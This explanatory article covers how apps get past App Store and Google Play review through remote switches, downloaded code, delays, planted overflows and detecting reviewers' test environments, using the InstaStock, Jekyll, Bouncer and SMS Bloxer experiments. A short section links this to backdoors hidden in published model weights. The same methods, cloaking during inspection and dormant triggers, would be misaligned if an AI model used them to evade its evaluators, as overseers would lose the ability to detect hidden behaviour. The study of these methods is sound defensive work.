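# How apps evade store review with dormant, remotely triggered or downloaded behaviour, and what this implies for screening AI models

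## What app store review checks, and when

An app store is an online shop from which people download apps to their phones. Apple runs the App Store for iPhones and iPads, and Google runs Google Play for phones that use its Android operating system. Both companies inspect each app before publishing it, and they also inspect updates. This process, called store review, combines automated and human checks.

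Reviewers examine an app for a few hours or days, usually on the store's own devices, while the developer controls what the app's server sends back. The same app may behave differently months later on a user's phone. Some developers use this to get gambling, fraud or spyware into a store that forbids them.

### One app, from the developer's account to the phone

To publish an iPhone app, a developer must first join Apple's developer programme, and Apple verifies her real-world identity. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the company issues the certificate she uses to sign her app only after this check. Apple regards this as a deterrent, since every app in the store then comes from an identifiable person or organisation.

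The developer also accepts a contract in which she promises not to "hide, misrepresent or obscure" any feature from Apple's reviewers. If she changes the app after submission, even to fix a bug, she must submit it again unless Apple permits otherwise. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted these terms in her 2021 order in *Epic v. Apple*, a lawsuit that the game maker Epic Games brought over Apple's control of the App Store.

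Once she has uploaded the calculator, automated tools can examine it in two ways. Static analysis means examining the code without running it. A tool can compare the file with known malware, list the permissions the app will request, and trace whether any of the code reads the user's contacts and sends them over the network. A developer can hinder this by scrambling the code, and no tool can examine code that the file does not contain. Dynamic analysis means running the app and watching which servers it contacts, which data it reads and what it displays. Scrambling gives less protection here because the code has to become workable before it runs. However, testers see only what the app does while they are watching.

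Google (2016) described an automated analyser that performed static and dynamic analysis on apps before publication and referred suspicious ones to a human analyst. Yu, Octeau and Ren (2018), of Google's Android security team, explained how the company fed the results of such analysis into machine-learning models. An excerpt of their post on the news site MacSurfer lists SMS fraud, phishing and privilege escalation (when an app gains powers that the system withholds from it) among the behaviours Google looked for. In Gonzalez Rogers's view, Apple was slower to automate. It now uses machine learning to compare apps with one another and to flag suspicious changes in updates, as described in Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), and human reviewers concentrate on what the software has flagged.

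The human reviewer's work is straightforward but hard to automate. In the account Gonzalez Rogers accepted, an Apple reviewer checks that the app matches its marketing description and that the access it requests suits its purpose. A Tic-Tac-Toe game that requests the camera or health data may fail review. Automated tools work from past threats, so they are weaker against new ones. An Apple witness testified that his team had found well-hidden features that the tools had missed.

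These reviewers have little time for each submission. The order puts their number at 500. If Apple still had 500 in 2025, when it reviewed 9.1 million submissions, each would have handled more than 70 per working day. The present number may well be higher, and software now does part of the work. Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take* (2026), a software vendor's page and so only a rough guide, puts the average time in review at one to two hours, after a longer wait in the queue. It also cites Apple's statement that 90% of submissions are reviewed in less than 24 hours, while Google warns that some accounts may wait seven days or more.

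After Apple approves an app, an iPhone runs its code only if the code has a valid signature, which is a cryptographic mark. According to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*, the phone checks the signature again as it loads each piece of code into memory, so that nobody can alter the app between official versions. In the European Union, people can also get iPhone apps from outside the App Store, and a developer may ask Apple for notarization only, a narrower check than full store review. Signing establishes who submitted the code and that it is unchanged, but not what the code will do when a server sends it an unexpected reply.

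The phone's operating system confines each app to a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data and from anything the user has not authorised. If a calculator app tries to use the microphone, the phone asks the user for permission. This protects users well against apps that try to take data without permission, but less well against apps that give users a reason to grant it. *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple's App Store for Months* (Heer, 2026) discusses an Italian company's spyware that stayed on the App Store for six months. Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian privacy group that analysed the app, found an "audio test" that needed microphone access because it played numbers and asked the user to repeat them. Features for removing duplicate contacts and pictures gave the app a pretext to request access to those too. A reviewer who checked whether each permission matched an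 advertised feature would have found that it did.

Later versions of the calculator also go through review and are then mostly installed automatically. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 46.6 billion automatic updates in an average week, compared with 0.7 billion that users started manually. People therefore seldom decide whether to install an update, and rely on the store to have inspected it.

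### Where the gap lies

An app's behaviour depends on more than its code. One can write it as a function of four things:

behaviour = f(code, server replies, surroundings, date)

The surroundings include the phone model, the country, the network and the person holding the device. Reviewers have the code, but they test it in only some combinations of these conditions. An app with ten on/off settings on its developer's server can run in 1,024 configurations, without counting differences in country or date.

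Each of the four offers a way past review. The developer can add new code after publication, usually by having the app download it. Loading and running code that was not part of the installed app is called dynamic code loading. She can also use a remote switch, a setting on her server that turns a function already in the app on or off. She can build in a delay, so that the calculator app works only as a calculator for some weeks. Or the app may detect that it is running on an emulator (a program that imitates a phone) or on an internet connection belonging to Apple or Google, and hide its unwanted functions. Showing reviewers one behaviour and chosen users another is called cloaking, and a developer can combine it with any of the other methods.

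If an app uses a remote switch or a delay, the unwanted function is already in the submitted file, where static analysis may find it. The finding can be hard to interpret, because honest developers also use remote settings to try a feature on a few users or turn off one that has broken. If the app instead downloads the code later, the file contains only the means of fetching it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Jekyll on iOS* that even checking every possible path through the submitted code cannot reveal behaviour that does not exist until after review.

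### The chance that testing catches hidden behaviour

A short calculation shows how far repeated dynamic testing can go. Suppose that hidden behaviour appears in a share p of test runs, that testers make n independent runs, and that they recognise the behaviour whenever they see it. One run misses it with probability 1 − p. All n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one run catches it is therefore

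1 − (1 − p)^n

If the behaviour appears in 1% of runs, testers who make 100 runs have about a 63% chance of catching it, because the chance of missing it every time is (0.99)^100, or about 0.37. They need 299 runs for a 95% chance. If the behaviour appears in one run in a thousand, 100 runs give them less than a 10% chance of catching it.

The two other assumptions, that runs are independent and that testers recognise the behaviour when it appears, matter as much as the numbers. Runs on the same phone, in the same country and in the same hour are hardly independent. If every run shares the one circumstance that decides whether the behaviour appears, 100 runs are no more likely to reveal it than one, and the chance stays at 1%. Testers also don't always recognise the behaviour. If they do so only half the time, the 63% drops to about 39%.

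The worst case for the tester is p = 0, when the formula gives 1 − 1^n = 0 for any number of runs. This can happen even when the behaviour is common among users, because p refers only to the testers' runs. If the calculator opens a casino for everyone in one country from 1 December, every user there sees it that month, but a reviewer who runs the app in California in October, with the phone's true date and location, does not.

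Repeating the test doesn't help here, so the tester has to change the conditions by moving the clock forward or connecting through the other country. That works if she guesses the right condition and can imitate it. If the developer's server controls whether the casino appears, she may have nothing to imitate, because the server can withhold it from everyone until the developer has seen the approval notice. Static analysis doesn't depend on triggering the casino, since an analyst can read its code without running it, but that code has to be in the file.

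### What the stores count

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%. The year before, it reviewed 7.77 million and rejected 1.93 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). Apple attributes the increase in submissions to AI tools that help people write software. Apple's May 2026 statement gives the figure of two million rejections in a passage about malicious software, but Heer suspected that it covered rejections for any reason. Apple's transparency report supports him, with 1,354,418 rejections under the performance guidelines and 151,159 under the safety guidelines, though a submission can count under several headings.

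The May statement also gives two smaller figures that are more relevant to evasion. Apple rejected over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features, about 1% of all rejections. It also removed nearly 59,000 apps for bait-and-switch, meaning that reviewers had approved them as ordinary games or utilities and their developers then altered them to commit financial fraud. As Heer noted, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts submissions and the second counts apps, and a developer may submit one app many times. The second is still more revealing, because all of those apps had passed review. Their number equals more than a third of the 166,899 apps that Apple removed that year for all reasons.

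Google reported in February 2026 that it had kept more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps off Google Play in 2025 and stopped over 255,000 from getting excessive access to sensitive data. It runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and keeps checking apps after publication. Unlike Apple, it gave no separate count of apps that changed their behaviour after approval.

None of these figures shows what share of deceptive apps a store catches, because nobody counts the ones it misses. The 59,000 bait-and-switch apps Apple caught would be 98% of the total if it missed 1,000, but only half if it missed 59,000. Next year's figure may rise because fraud has grown or because detection has improved, and an outsider cannot tell which.

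At trial, both sides cited rejection rates, but Gonzalez Rogers remarked in a footnote that these do not measure the error rate, since Apple may approve or reject an app for good or bad reasons. The best evidence she had was testimony from Apple's former head of app review, who put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, which she thought relatively small. The figure is old, and her order does not separate wrongful approvals from wrongful rejections. She also found that Apple had limited ability to stop apps that change after review, though she allowed that its later use of dynamic analysis might partly address this.

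The misses that become public tend to be found by people outside the store who went looking. Apple removed the Italian spyware after researchers warned it. The app had fewer than 5,000 downloads and no known victims, according to the *404 Media* report that Heer quoted. He concluded that outsiders can't judge how unusual the case was.

### Model weights and model hubs

AI developers publish trained models much as app developers publish apps. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model responds usefully to a prompt, the text or other input a user gives it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. People share models on hubs such as Hugging Face, and a hub can inspect an upload before or after it appears. But an analyst cannot read weights line by line like the instructions in a program. An uploader may have planted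 a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger arrives, perhaps a particular phrase in the prompt, and the backdoor is spread through the same numbers as everything else the model can do. The person who downloads the model can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples they choose. They can do this on their own computer, where the hub cannot inspect the result.

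## Research apps that passed Apple's review

Most of what outsiders know about evasion comes from apps that were caught, and their makers seldom explain their methods. Security researchers have provided better-documented cases by submitting their own apps with hidden functions to Apple and publishing the results. In 2011 Charlie Miller, who had once worked for the US National Security Agency, won approval for a stock-price app that could download and run any code he chose. In 2013 a team at Georgia Tech won approval for a news app that downloaded no code but could film users and post tweets without their knowledge. The news app is harder for a store to guard against because the team put the flaws it relied on into the app itself, whereas Miller relied on a flaw in the iPhone that Apple could repair.

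### InstaStock and the browser's exception

To run new code, Miller had to get around code signing. *Don't Hassle The Hoff* (Miller, 2011), his slides for a conference in Taiwan, describes how the iPhone enforces it. Memory is divided into pages, and an app may write to a page or run its contents as code, but not both. Only pages from the signed file can run. An app can download anything, but the download goes into data pages, which the phone will not run.

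This rule slowed down web browsing. A browser runs the JavaScript programs in web pages faster if it translates them into the phone's own machine code while the page is open, a technique called just-in-time compilation. Apple cannot sign this code in advance, so the code needs memory that is both writable and runnable. In iOS 4.3 Apple made an exception for Nitro, Safari's JavaScript engine. An app could claim one such region of memory, once, if its signature included a special permission called an entitlement. Safari had the entitlement, but ordinary apps from the store did not.

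Miller found that iOS checked for the entitlement only when a memory request carried a certain label, so an app that left out the label got the region anyway. Daring Fireball's *Charlie Miller Finds and Exploits a Vulnerability in iOS Code Signing Enforcement* (2011) quotes him telling *Forbes*, "In this one weird little corner case, it's possible." Next, he copied the phone's own code-library loader into the region and changed the copy to accept unsigned libraries. He could then write a library, put it on his server and have the app run it.

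When InstaStock started, it checked Miller's server for a library and loaded it if there was one. Otherwise, the app only listed stock prices. This combines dynamic code loading with a remote switch. As long as Miller kept the server empty during review, a reviewer would see only a stock ticker, no matter how long they tested the app.

The submitted file still contained the means of fetching the code. Miller submitted two apps with the same hidden mechanism. Apple rejected one, The Daily Hoff, for reasons unrelated to malware. It also rejected InstaStock at first, for using system functions closed to outside developers, and Miller thought he had been caught, but Apple then accepted the app. He concluded that the inspection was not very close. This is a reasonable inference, since the app tried to download a file, did unusual arithmetic on memory addresses and jumped to the resulting addresses,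 and its author was known for breaking into iPhones. A static analysis that followed up those signs would at least have raised questions. InstaStock's initial rejection suggests that Apple's checks did detect something, though perhaps not the signs that mattered.

Once a library was running, it could copy the phone's pictures and contacts and give Miller a remote shell, a command line for operating the phone from a distance, according to The Register's *Apple expels serial hacker for publishing iPhone exploit*. Miller had already told Apple about the flaw and said the company was working on a fix, International Business Times' *Apple security expert finds apps-software bug* reported. Apple approved the app in September 2011, Miller revealed its hidden function on 7 November, and Apple expelled him from its developer programme within hours.

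Apple fixed the flaw three days later, in iOS 5.0.1. *About the security content of iOS 5.0.1 Software Update* attributes it to a logic error in the checks on memory requests and adds that versions before iOS 4.3 did not have it, so the flaw arrived with the exception for the browser. Miller had found a different flaw in 2009, when iOS 2 let a program use the phone's debugging features to overwrite signed code and run the result. Apple fixed that one by disabling debugging on phones as sold to the public. In both cases Apple could fix the problem by changing the phone, without making its reviewers better at spotting such apps.

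### How Jekyll rearranged approved code

After the repair, an app could again run only code that Apple had signed. A signature fixes which instructions an app contains, but the order in which they run can depend on what the app receives while it is running. Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech used this to build an attack that ran instructions Apple had reviewed in an order it had not reviewed.

Attackers had long reused a program's code in this way. The usual form, return-oriented programming, dates from 2007 and strings together short fragments of existing code. Normally the attacker has to search somebody else's program for useful fragments. A dishonest app developer has an easier job because she writes the program herself, so she can include the fragments she will need and the flaw she will later use to break in.

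The paper explains the method with a greeting-card app, which works in six steps:

1. Connect to the developer's server and download greeting cards.
2. Read the user's address book into memory.
3. Send a greeting to the contacts, and record whether that worked.
4. If it failed, continue to steps 5 and 6.
5. Turn the failure code into a short text.
6. Send the text to the server as a failure report.

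The app reads the address book into memory at step 2 and uses it at step 3 to send greetings. Only step 6 sends anything to the developer, and it sends just the short text from step 5. Wang and colleagues assume that Apple's static analysis can trace private data as it leaves the phone. Such a tool would find code that reads the address book and code that sends data out, but no path from the first to the second. A human reviewer would not object either, because a greeting-card app needs both contacts and a network connection.

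The planted flaw is in step 1. When a program calls a function, it stores in memory the location where it should resume once the function has finished. The function that downloads the cards sets aside a fixed amount of space and does not properly check that the data fit. If the server sends data of the right shape, they spill over and overwrite the stored location with another. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and it is a common mistake in legitimate software.

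Once the app is on a user's phone, the server sends such a card. The app reads the address book as usual, then jumps to step 6 and sends the address book to the server as if it were a failure report. It then returns to step 3 and sends the greetings, so the user notices nothing. Every instruction was in the file that Apple reviewed and signed, and only their order, 1, 2, 6, 3, is new.

An iPhone loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so the server cannot know in advance where step 6 is. To find out, the team planted another flaw that made the app reveal its location in a message that looked ordinary. Some attacks also needed code fragments that a normal app would not contain, so the team hid these in parts of the program that never run. The conditions for running those parts are always false, but they take a complicated calculation to evaluate. To keep testers from triggering the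 flaws by accident, the team encrypted the traffic with the server and made each flaw depend on special conditions.

### The test on Apple's store

Wang and colleagues built the real app from News:yc, an open-source news reader, which they changed to fetch its news from their server. They added the fragments and the flaws, which specially written news items would trigger. As a precaution, the server sent those items only to the internet addresses of the team's own phones. Apple approved the app after seven days. The team installed it on their phones and immediately withdrew it from sale. According to *Apple's App Store review process missed Georgia Tech Jekyll*, it was available for only a few minutes in March 2013. Apple's download figures confirmed that nobody else had installed it.

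They then attacked their own phones. The newest version of the system they tried was iOS 6.1.2.

| Attack, without the user's knowledge | iOS 5 | iOS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Send text messages | worked | blocked |
| Send email | worked | blocked |
| Post tweets | worked | worked |
| Record video with the camera | worked | worked |
| Dial any number | worked | worked |
| Switch Bluetooth on or off | worked | worked |
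| Read the phone's identity numbers | worked | worked |
| Crash the Safari browser | worked | worked |
| Restart the phone through a flaw in the system's core | worked | not shown |

Most of these attacks depended on private functions, which are parts of iOS that Apple reserves for its own software. An app that called them openly would almost certainly fail review. For example, any app could propose a tweet, but iOS displayed it in a window and sent it only if the user tapped "Send". The team recorded which internal functions ran after the tap and had their app call them directly, so it could tweet without asking the user.

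Text messages and email had the same weakness in iOS 5. In iOS 6, Apple moved the message window into a separate system process, where an app could no longer reach the function behind the button. Apple made this change before the team disclosed their work, and it protected users even from an app that had passed review. The camera had no comparable protection. In iOS 6, apps needed the user's explicit consent for only a few things, including location, contacts and push notifications, and the sandbox gave every app much the same broad access to the rest.

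*Remotely Assembled Malware Blows Past Apple's Screening Process* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) reports that Apple ran the app for only a few seconds during its review. Long Lu, one of the researchers, told the magazine that Apple was "mostly doing a static analysis". A longer run would not have revealed the attack, because the server withheld the harmful news items from Apple's phones.

These experiments show that such apps could get through review, but give little evidence of how often. Counting The Daily Hoff, researchers submitted three apps to Apple, and as far as anyone knows Apple didn't identify the hidden function in any of them. A store that caught 63% of such apps would still miss three in a row about 5% of the time, and these three are weaker evidence than three independent tests because two of them shared an author and the same hidden code.

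### Which parts of the argument are theorem

Wang and colleagues report that one app passed review, and they argue more generally that pre-publication review cannot reliably detect this kind of app. Their reasons concern the paths through a program and the limits of computation.

The argument about paths uses the control-flow graph, a map of every route through a program if it runs as written. Checking all of them is called complete path coverage. In the greeting-card app, no route on the map leads directly from step 2 to step 6, so complete coverage would still miss the leak. But the map leaves out what happens when the app receives an oversized card, which makes it jump from step 2 to step 6. The leak is therefore latent in the submitted file, unlike InstaStock's libraries, which were on Miller's server. An analyst who fed the app an oversized card could see it behave abnormally. This wouldn't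 reveal the developer's intent, but she wouldn't need to know it, since the attack fails if the developer has to fix the overflow.

According to the paper, finding all such flaws by static analysis alone is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in finite time for every case. The classic undecidable problem is whether a program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can settle it. For any program P, one can write an app that first runs P and then, if P finishes, copies too much data into too small a space. This overflow can happen only if P finishes. A tool that found every overflow without false alarms would therefore also tell us whether P finishes, which Turing showed is impossible to do for every P.

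The theorem rules out a perfect detector, but not an imperfect one that errs on the side of caution. A store could reject any app that its tools cannot prove free of overflows. No app with an overflow would then pass, but the store would also reject a great many harmless apps. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular app is impossible to analyse. A phone's memory is finite, so in principle one could try every possible input. This is hopeless in practice, because a greeting card of just 100 bytes can take 256^100 values, or about 10^241.

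The store's obstacle is mostly cost. Apple receives the compiled program without its source code, which makes analysis harder, and encryption and complicated triggers defeat tools that feed an app random input. Wang and colleagues add that clearing every app of flaws would lengthen a process that developers already found slow, and that this makes it economically infeasible for Apple. They may well be right, but they were judging what Apple would pay in 2013 and did not estimate the cost. Better tools or a store more willing to turn developers away could change that judgement, but not the proof about undecidability.

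Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether a bug is intentional, because a planted overflow can look just like an accidental one. Tielei Wang told iMore, in *Researchers sneak 'Jekyll app' malware into App Store, exploit their own code*, that Apple would have to detect "intended bugs in third party apps". If a store finds a planted overflow, the developer can apologise, fix it and plant another.

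The team's prototype would have been easier to catch than their argument suggests. Some of its fragments sat in code that no normal run of the app could reach, and the team concedes that a reviewer might detect and remove such dead code. Some of the fragments were hand-written machine instructions that moved data between memory and the processor or jumped to an address supplied from elsewhere. Finding a collection of these in unreachable code would have given a careful analyst good reason to ask questions, even if she could not tell what they were for. The store could also have routinely deleted all unreachable code, and the attacks that needed it would have failed.

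The authors reply that a developer could take every fragment from code that does real work in the app, though they did not build such an app. Miller's slides lend the claim some support. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own in 2010 and 2011, attackers who could not plant anything beforehand wrote programs that stole an iPhone's text messages or address book entirely by reusing code already on the phone.

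### Countermeasures and Apple's reply

If review can't reliably find the flaws, the phone can try to limit how attackers use them. The most directly relevant countermeasure is control-flow integrity, in which the phone checks, while an app runs, that each jump goes somewhere the program's structure allows. In the greeting-card app, the jump from step 2 to step 6 would fail this check, and the phone could stop the app. Wang and colleagues expected this to make Jekyll apps considerably harder to design. A skilled attacker could still corrupt the data the program uses to make decisions, or chain whole functions together, but the app might then look more suspicious to reviewers. At the time, the two versions of these checks that researchers had built for iPhones worked only on jailbroken phones, whose owners had disabled Apple's restrictions. The checks also slowed programs down.

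Languages such as Java prevent overflows by checking that data fit the space set aside for them. If every app were written in such a language, a developer could not plant this kind of flaw. But native iPhone apps were then written in Objective-C, which allows overflows, so Apple would have had to turn away most of its existing developers or make them rewrite their apps. Another proposal was to shuffle a program's memory more finely, so that one leaked address would no longer reveal the position of everything else. The app would then have to leak more, which would make it easier to notice.

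Finer permissions do little against an app that gives users a reason to grant them, as the Italian spyware did with its audio test. The greeting-card app needs the address book to send cards, and once it has read the contacts, it is very hard to stop it from passing them on. Apple could also try to block apps from using its private functions. The researchers thought this would be difficult because Apple's public libraries depend on the private ones and load them into the same memory, so an app can reach both by using only what is allowed.

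The paper's main recommendation was for Apple to support security monitoring of apps while they run, which it did not allow on iPhones at the time. A monitor could check the new sequence of instructions once it exists, without having to predict it. It would still have to tell a stolen address book from an ordinary message to a server, and the paper does not work out how.

The team had disclosed the whole scheme to Apple in March 2013, five months before presenting the paper. An Apple spokesman told MIT Technology Review that the company had made some changes to iOS in response but did not specify them, according to Consumerist's *Researchers Find Way To Sneak Malicious Apps Through iOS App Store* (2013). Some of the changes became visible on 18 September, when Apple released iOS 7. Its security notes credit Wang's team and researchers in Singapore with reporting a flaw in the system's Twitter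 service, according to VulDB's *Apple iOS up to 6.1.4 Twitter access control*. Sandboxed apps could send requests straight to the service until Apple made it check who was sending them.

NVD's *CVE-2013-5156*, a similar entry in the US government's register of software flaws, concerns apps that used the same direct approach to get around restrictions on phone calls. The iOS 7 notes from Apple (2013) also credit the Singapore group with finding that a sandboxed app could keep guessing the phone's passcode, even if the owner had set the phone to erase itself after too many wrong attempts. Apple dealt with this by requiring an additional entitlement.

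These repairs each protect one service against every app, as the separate message window did in iOS 6, but they do not stop a developer from planting an overflow and rearranging the app's signed code. On iOS 7, the greeting-card app could still have sent its developer the address book of anyone who had let it read their contacts.

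## Research apps that passed Google's automated review

Miller needed a flaw in Apple's system to run unreviewed code on an iPhone. On Android he could have used a documented function, because Android let an app load code from any source without checking it. Google's store, renamed from Android Market to Google Play in 2012, also let developers publish apps without an approval process.

In February 2012 Google revealed that it had been scanning these uploads with a service codenamed Bouncer. Writing for Google in *Android and Security*, Lockheimer (2012) said that Bouncer checked each new app for known malware and compared it with apps Google had analysed earlier. It also ran every app in a simulated phone on Google's servers to look for hidden behaviour. Google scanned apps already in the store too, and checked new developer accounts for people it had previously expelled.

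Lockheimer reported that potentially malicious downloads fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, while the number of Android phones was growing fast. That figure can include only downloads that Google recognised as potentially malicious, so it would leave out any app that got past Bouncer and stayed undiscovered.

### How two researchers looked inside Bouncer

Google did not explain how the simulated phone worked, so Miller and another security researcher, Jon Oberheide, investigated it by uploading their own apps. In *Dissecting the Android Bouncer*, Oberheide and Miller (2012) describe starting with a simple app that contacted their server whenever it ran. After they uploaded the file, filled in the description and pressed "Save", but before they published the app, their server received a request from a Google internet address. They could therefore study Bouncer without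 exposing users to their experiments. A criminal could have used the same method to improve an app over several uploads before publishing it.

They then submitted an app that gave them a remote shell, as InstaStock had given Miller, and used it to explore Bouncer's test phone while the app ran. They found that Bouncer ran each app for about five minutes on an emulated phone and allowed it to use the internet.

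The emulated phone differed from a real one in several ways, and an app could look for any of them:

- **The underlying system.** Files and settings contained the name of the emulator and of the imitation processor.
- **User data.** The phone had an invented owner with a Google account, but almost no contacts. Its few files included pictures of a cat and of Lady Gaga.
- **Network address.** Its requests came from blocks of internet addresses registered to Google.
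- **Timing.** The run was short, and the emulator was much slower than a physical phone.

Bouncer also tapped buttons in a predictable way, unlike a person. The researchers displayed a licence agreement in which the user promised not to be Bouncer, and Bouncer tapped to accept it.

Security researchers call this kind of recognition fingerprinting. The developer has the easier task, because she needs only one clue, while the store has to hide them all. Suppose that an emulator differs from a real phone in 20 independent ways and that Google has a 95% chance of hiding each one. Google would hide all 20 with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an app that checks every one would still find a clue about two times in three. The developer can also tolerate mistakes. One identifier that Oberheide and Miller saw in Bouncer also appeared on some older phones, but an app that mistook such a phone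 for Bouncer would only have missed one potential victim.

Google caught the pair a few times when they tried something blatant. They inferred from the requests to their server that Bouncer referred suspicious apps to a human analyst, who worked from a different block of IP addresses. They also inferred that Google closed the developer's account if the analyst judged the app malicious. They once sent commands to the analyst, thinking they had reached their own remote shell. Google suspended Miller's account, so he was banned from both stores.

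The researchers learned less about Bouncer's static analysis. When an app contained the name of a certain system folder, it never contacted their server, which suggested that a static check had stopped it before the dynamic run. When they changed the app to assemble the name while running, it did contact the server. This is the weakness of static analysis against scrambled code, though the evidence is one folder name and a guess about why the first version never contacted the server.

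Some of their advice to Google was easy to follow, such as hiding the emulator's name and using more varied internet addresses. They thought convincingly imitating a real person's phone would be much harder, and expected that dynamic analysis would never be perfect. They suggested that Google rely more on what it knew about the account behind an app. Google was already doing some of this, and had rejected a payment card belonging to Miller's wife after he used the same internet address to open another account. They also wanted Android to adopt code signing, which would make both static and dynamic analysis easier by limiting what an app could run after review.

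### SMS Bloxer

A month later, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Nicholas Percoco and Sean Schulte of the security firm Trustwave presented an app that had gone further, because Google had published it. SMS Bloxer let people block text messages from numbers they chose. The team priced it at $49.95 so that nobody would buy it, since similar apps cost about $2 or nothing. Percoco was the only customer, according to *Black Hat 2012* (2012), a press story from before the talk. He and Schulte watched the app around the clock, ready to disable it if anyone else installed it.

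According to SC Media's *Black Hat*, the first version of the app did nothing harmful but reported to Trustwave each time it ran, which revealed the internet addresses Bouncer used. The team then changed the app to act maliciously only when it ran from other addresses.

Trustwave added functions to SMS Bloxer through Android's JavaScript bridge. An app can contain a web view, a browser window inside the app. The bridge lets JavaScript in the page call functions in the app's own code, so whoever edits the page can change what the app does without submitting an update. Percoco said that Facebook and LinkedIn used the method for their own apps. Trustwave used it to make SMS Bloxer steadily more harmful, until the app could steal contacts, photos and text messages, open any web page and help to flood a website with traffic. Bouncer scanned the app repeatedly during its two weeks in the store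 without flagging it.

Press accounts differ on how the experiment ended. According to SC Media, Bouncer flagged the app after the team made it run every second, and Google suspended the developer account. *When good Android apps go bad* (2012), a repost of an interview with Percoco, mentions 11 updates and reports that the app was detected after the researchers removed the technique that had hidden its malicious functions. Both accounts may be true, and in both, Google caught the app only after the researchers had made it more conspicuous.

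The test measured only the scanner. SMS Bloxer had no customers, so Google received no complaints and had no victims' phones to examine. A criminal app with thousands of users might have attracted attention sooner, but a criminal who already had the stolen data might not mind losing the account after two weeks.

Percoco concluded that Bouncer was effective against obvious malware but that a determined developer could beat it. He claimed that even a person reading the code would probably not have recognised the app as malicious. But he also told Network World that detection might need more manual testing (story reproduced in MacSurfer's *Black Hat demo*, 2012). Both remarks can be true if the tester uses the app on an ordinary phone, outside Google's network, instead of reading its code. Percoco said Google acknowledged both research teams' findings and promised to improve Bouncer.

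### A downloader that Google published

In *Execute This!* (2014), Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues tested a simpler method at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their app had one screen, with a download button and a log. When the user pressed the button, the app fetched a file from the team's server and ran whatever code it contained. The app did not try to detect Bouncer.

They submitted it in April 2013, and Google accepted it within about 90 minutes. The server's records showed that Bouncer had not requested the file. By July, 255 people had installed the app without any advertising, and Google had neither checked it again nor removed it. Users were in no danger, because the server answered only the team's own phones and the code it sent only opened the browser.

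The team never offered Google anything malicious, so the experiment didn't test whether Bouncer would have recognised malware in the download. But Google did publish an app whose only function was to run unknown code, without looking at that code.

The team also tested commercial antivirus programs. They submitted a known piece of Android malware to two services that run many scanners at once. On one service 33 of 46 scanners detected it, and on the other all seven did. Then they submitted a downloader that fetched the same malware and asked the user to install it. No scanner flagged the downloader, though some on the second service had contacted the team's server.

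### How often honest apps load code

A store could respond by banning every app that loads code from elsewhere. To see how such a ban would affect existing apps, Poeplau and colleagues wrote a static analysis tool and ran it on 1,632 apps chosen at random from those with more than a million installations. The tool looked for five ways an app can run code from elsewhere. It also checked whether attackers could substitute their own code, for example because the app downloaded the file over an unencrypted connection or stored it where other apps could change it.

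| Method | Apps using it | Apps open to code injection |
|---|---|---|
| Loading Java code from a file | 83 | 31 |
| Loading code from another installed app | 13 | 13 |
| Loading native machine code | 70 | 0 |
| Asking the user to install a further app | 155 | 117 |
| Running a separate program | 379 | not assessed |
| At least one of these | 530 (32%) | 151 (9.25%) |

The 32% overstates how many apps fetched new code. Most of it comes from the last method, which apps often used to run programs already on the phone. Some apps contained it only in general Java libraries, which used it on other systems. Going by the table, between 155 and 321 apps (10% to 20%) used at least one of the other methods. The range is wide because some apps used several.

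Developers often had ordinary reasons for loading code from outside their apps. In April 2013, Facebook tested new versions on some of its users by having its app install them directly, because Google Play did not yet let developers test versions on selected users. Several apps could share a common library that the user installed once. Advertising companies updated the code they supplied to other people's apps without waiting for each developer to publish a new version. A messaging app loaded visual themes and a game loaded extra levels, both of which usually contained code as well as pictures and text.

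The 9.25% are legitimate apps that left their users open to attack by others. One game with at least five million installations contained an advertising library that updated itself over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the same wireless network could replace the update. The library compared the file with a checksum, a short number computed from its contents, but the checksum arrived over the same connection, so the attacker could replace that too. The attacker's code would then run inside the game with all the game's permissions. The company behind the library told the team that more than 10,000 apps used it, and released a version without the flaw within days.

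The team considered 9.25% a lower bound because the tool was conservative about calling an app vulnerable. But the tool did not check whether the risky code ran in normal use, and the team confirmed its results by hand only for two smaller sets, the 50 most popular free apps in November 2012 and in August 2013. Three apps were vulnerable in the first set and eight in the second. Much of the risk in the second set came from two tools for distributing trial versions, and it affected only people who had joined a developer's test programme.

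### Whether a store can see all the code

Poeplau and colleagues consider any vetting done away from the phone conceptually flawed because the store cannot examine code that arrives after review. The store also cannot treat the ability to load code as proof of malice, since so many legitimate apps have it. If the 32% held for all of the million apps that Google Play offered in July 2013, a ban on loading code would have affected about 325,000 of them.

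The claim about what a store can see holds for any phone that accepts code from anywhere, even if Google improves its testing. The claim about honest apps is weaker, because a store could write a narrower ban. *DyDroid*, a later study of more than 46,000 Android apps, found only 27 (about 0.06%) that broke Google Play's policy by running code from remote servers. The study could count only code that loaded during its tests, and the policy may have deterred other developers. Still, a ban on code from remote servers might hurt few honest developers.

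In April 2013 Google banned apps from updating their own code outside Google Play, but Poeplau and colleagues noted that the rule did not cover every method of loading code and that nothing on the phone enforced it. They also found that it was sometimes difficult to tell whether an app loaded code at all, which makes such a rule harder to enforce. Their own tool failed to finish within an hour on 10% of the apps.

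The researchers proposed moving the check onto the phone. Whenever an app asked Android to load code, the phone would compute a fingerprint of the file and refuse to load it unless the fingerprint was on a list signed by a verifier the user trusted. Their modified version of Android blocked every loading method they tried, as well as their attacks on legitimate apps. Unlike on an iPhone, the user could choose among several verifiers. Developers would have had to submit every extra piece of code for approval, and the phone's manufacturer would have had to install a new version of Android.

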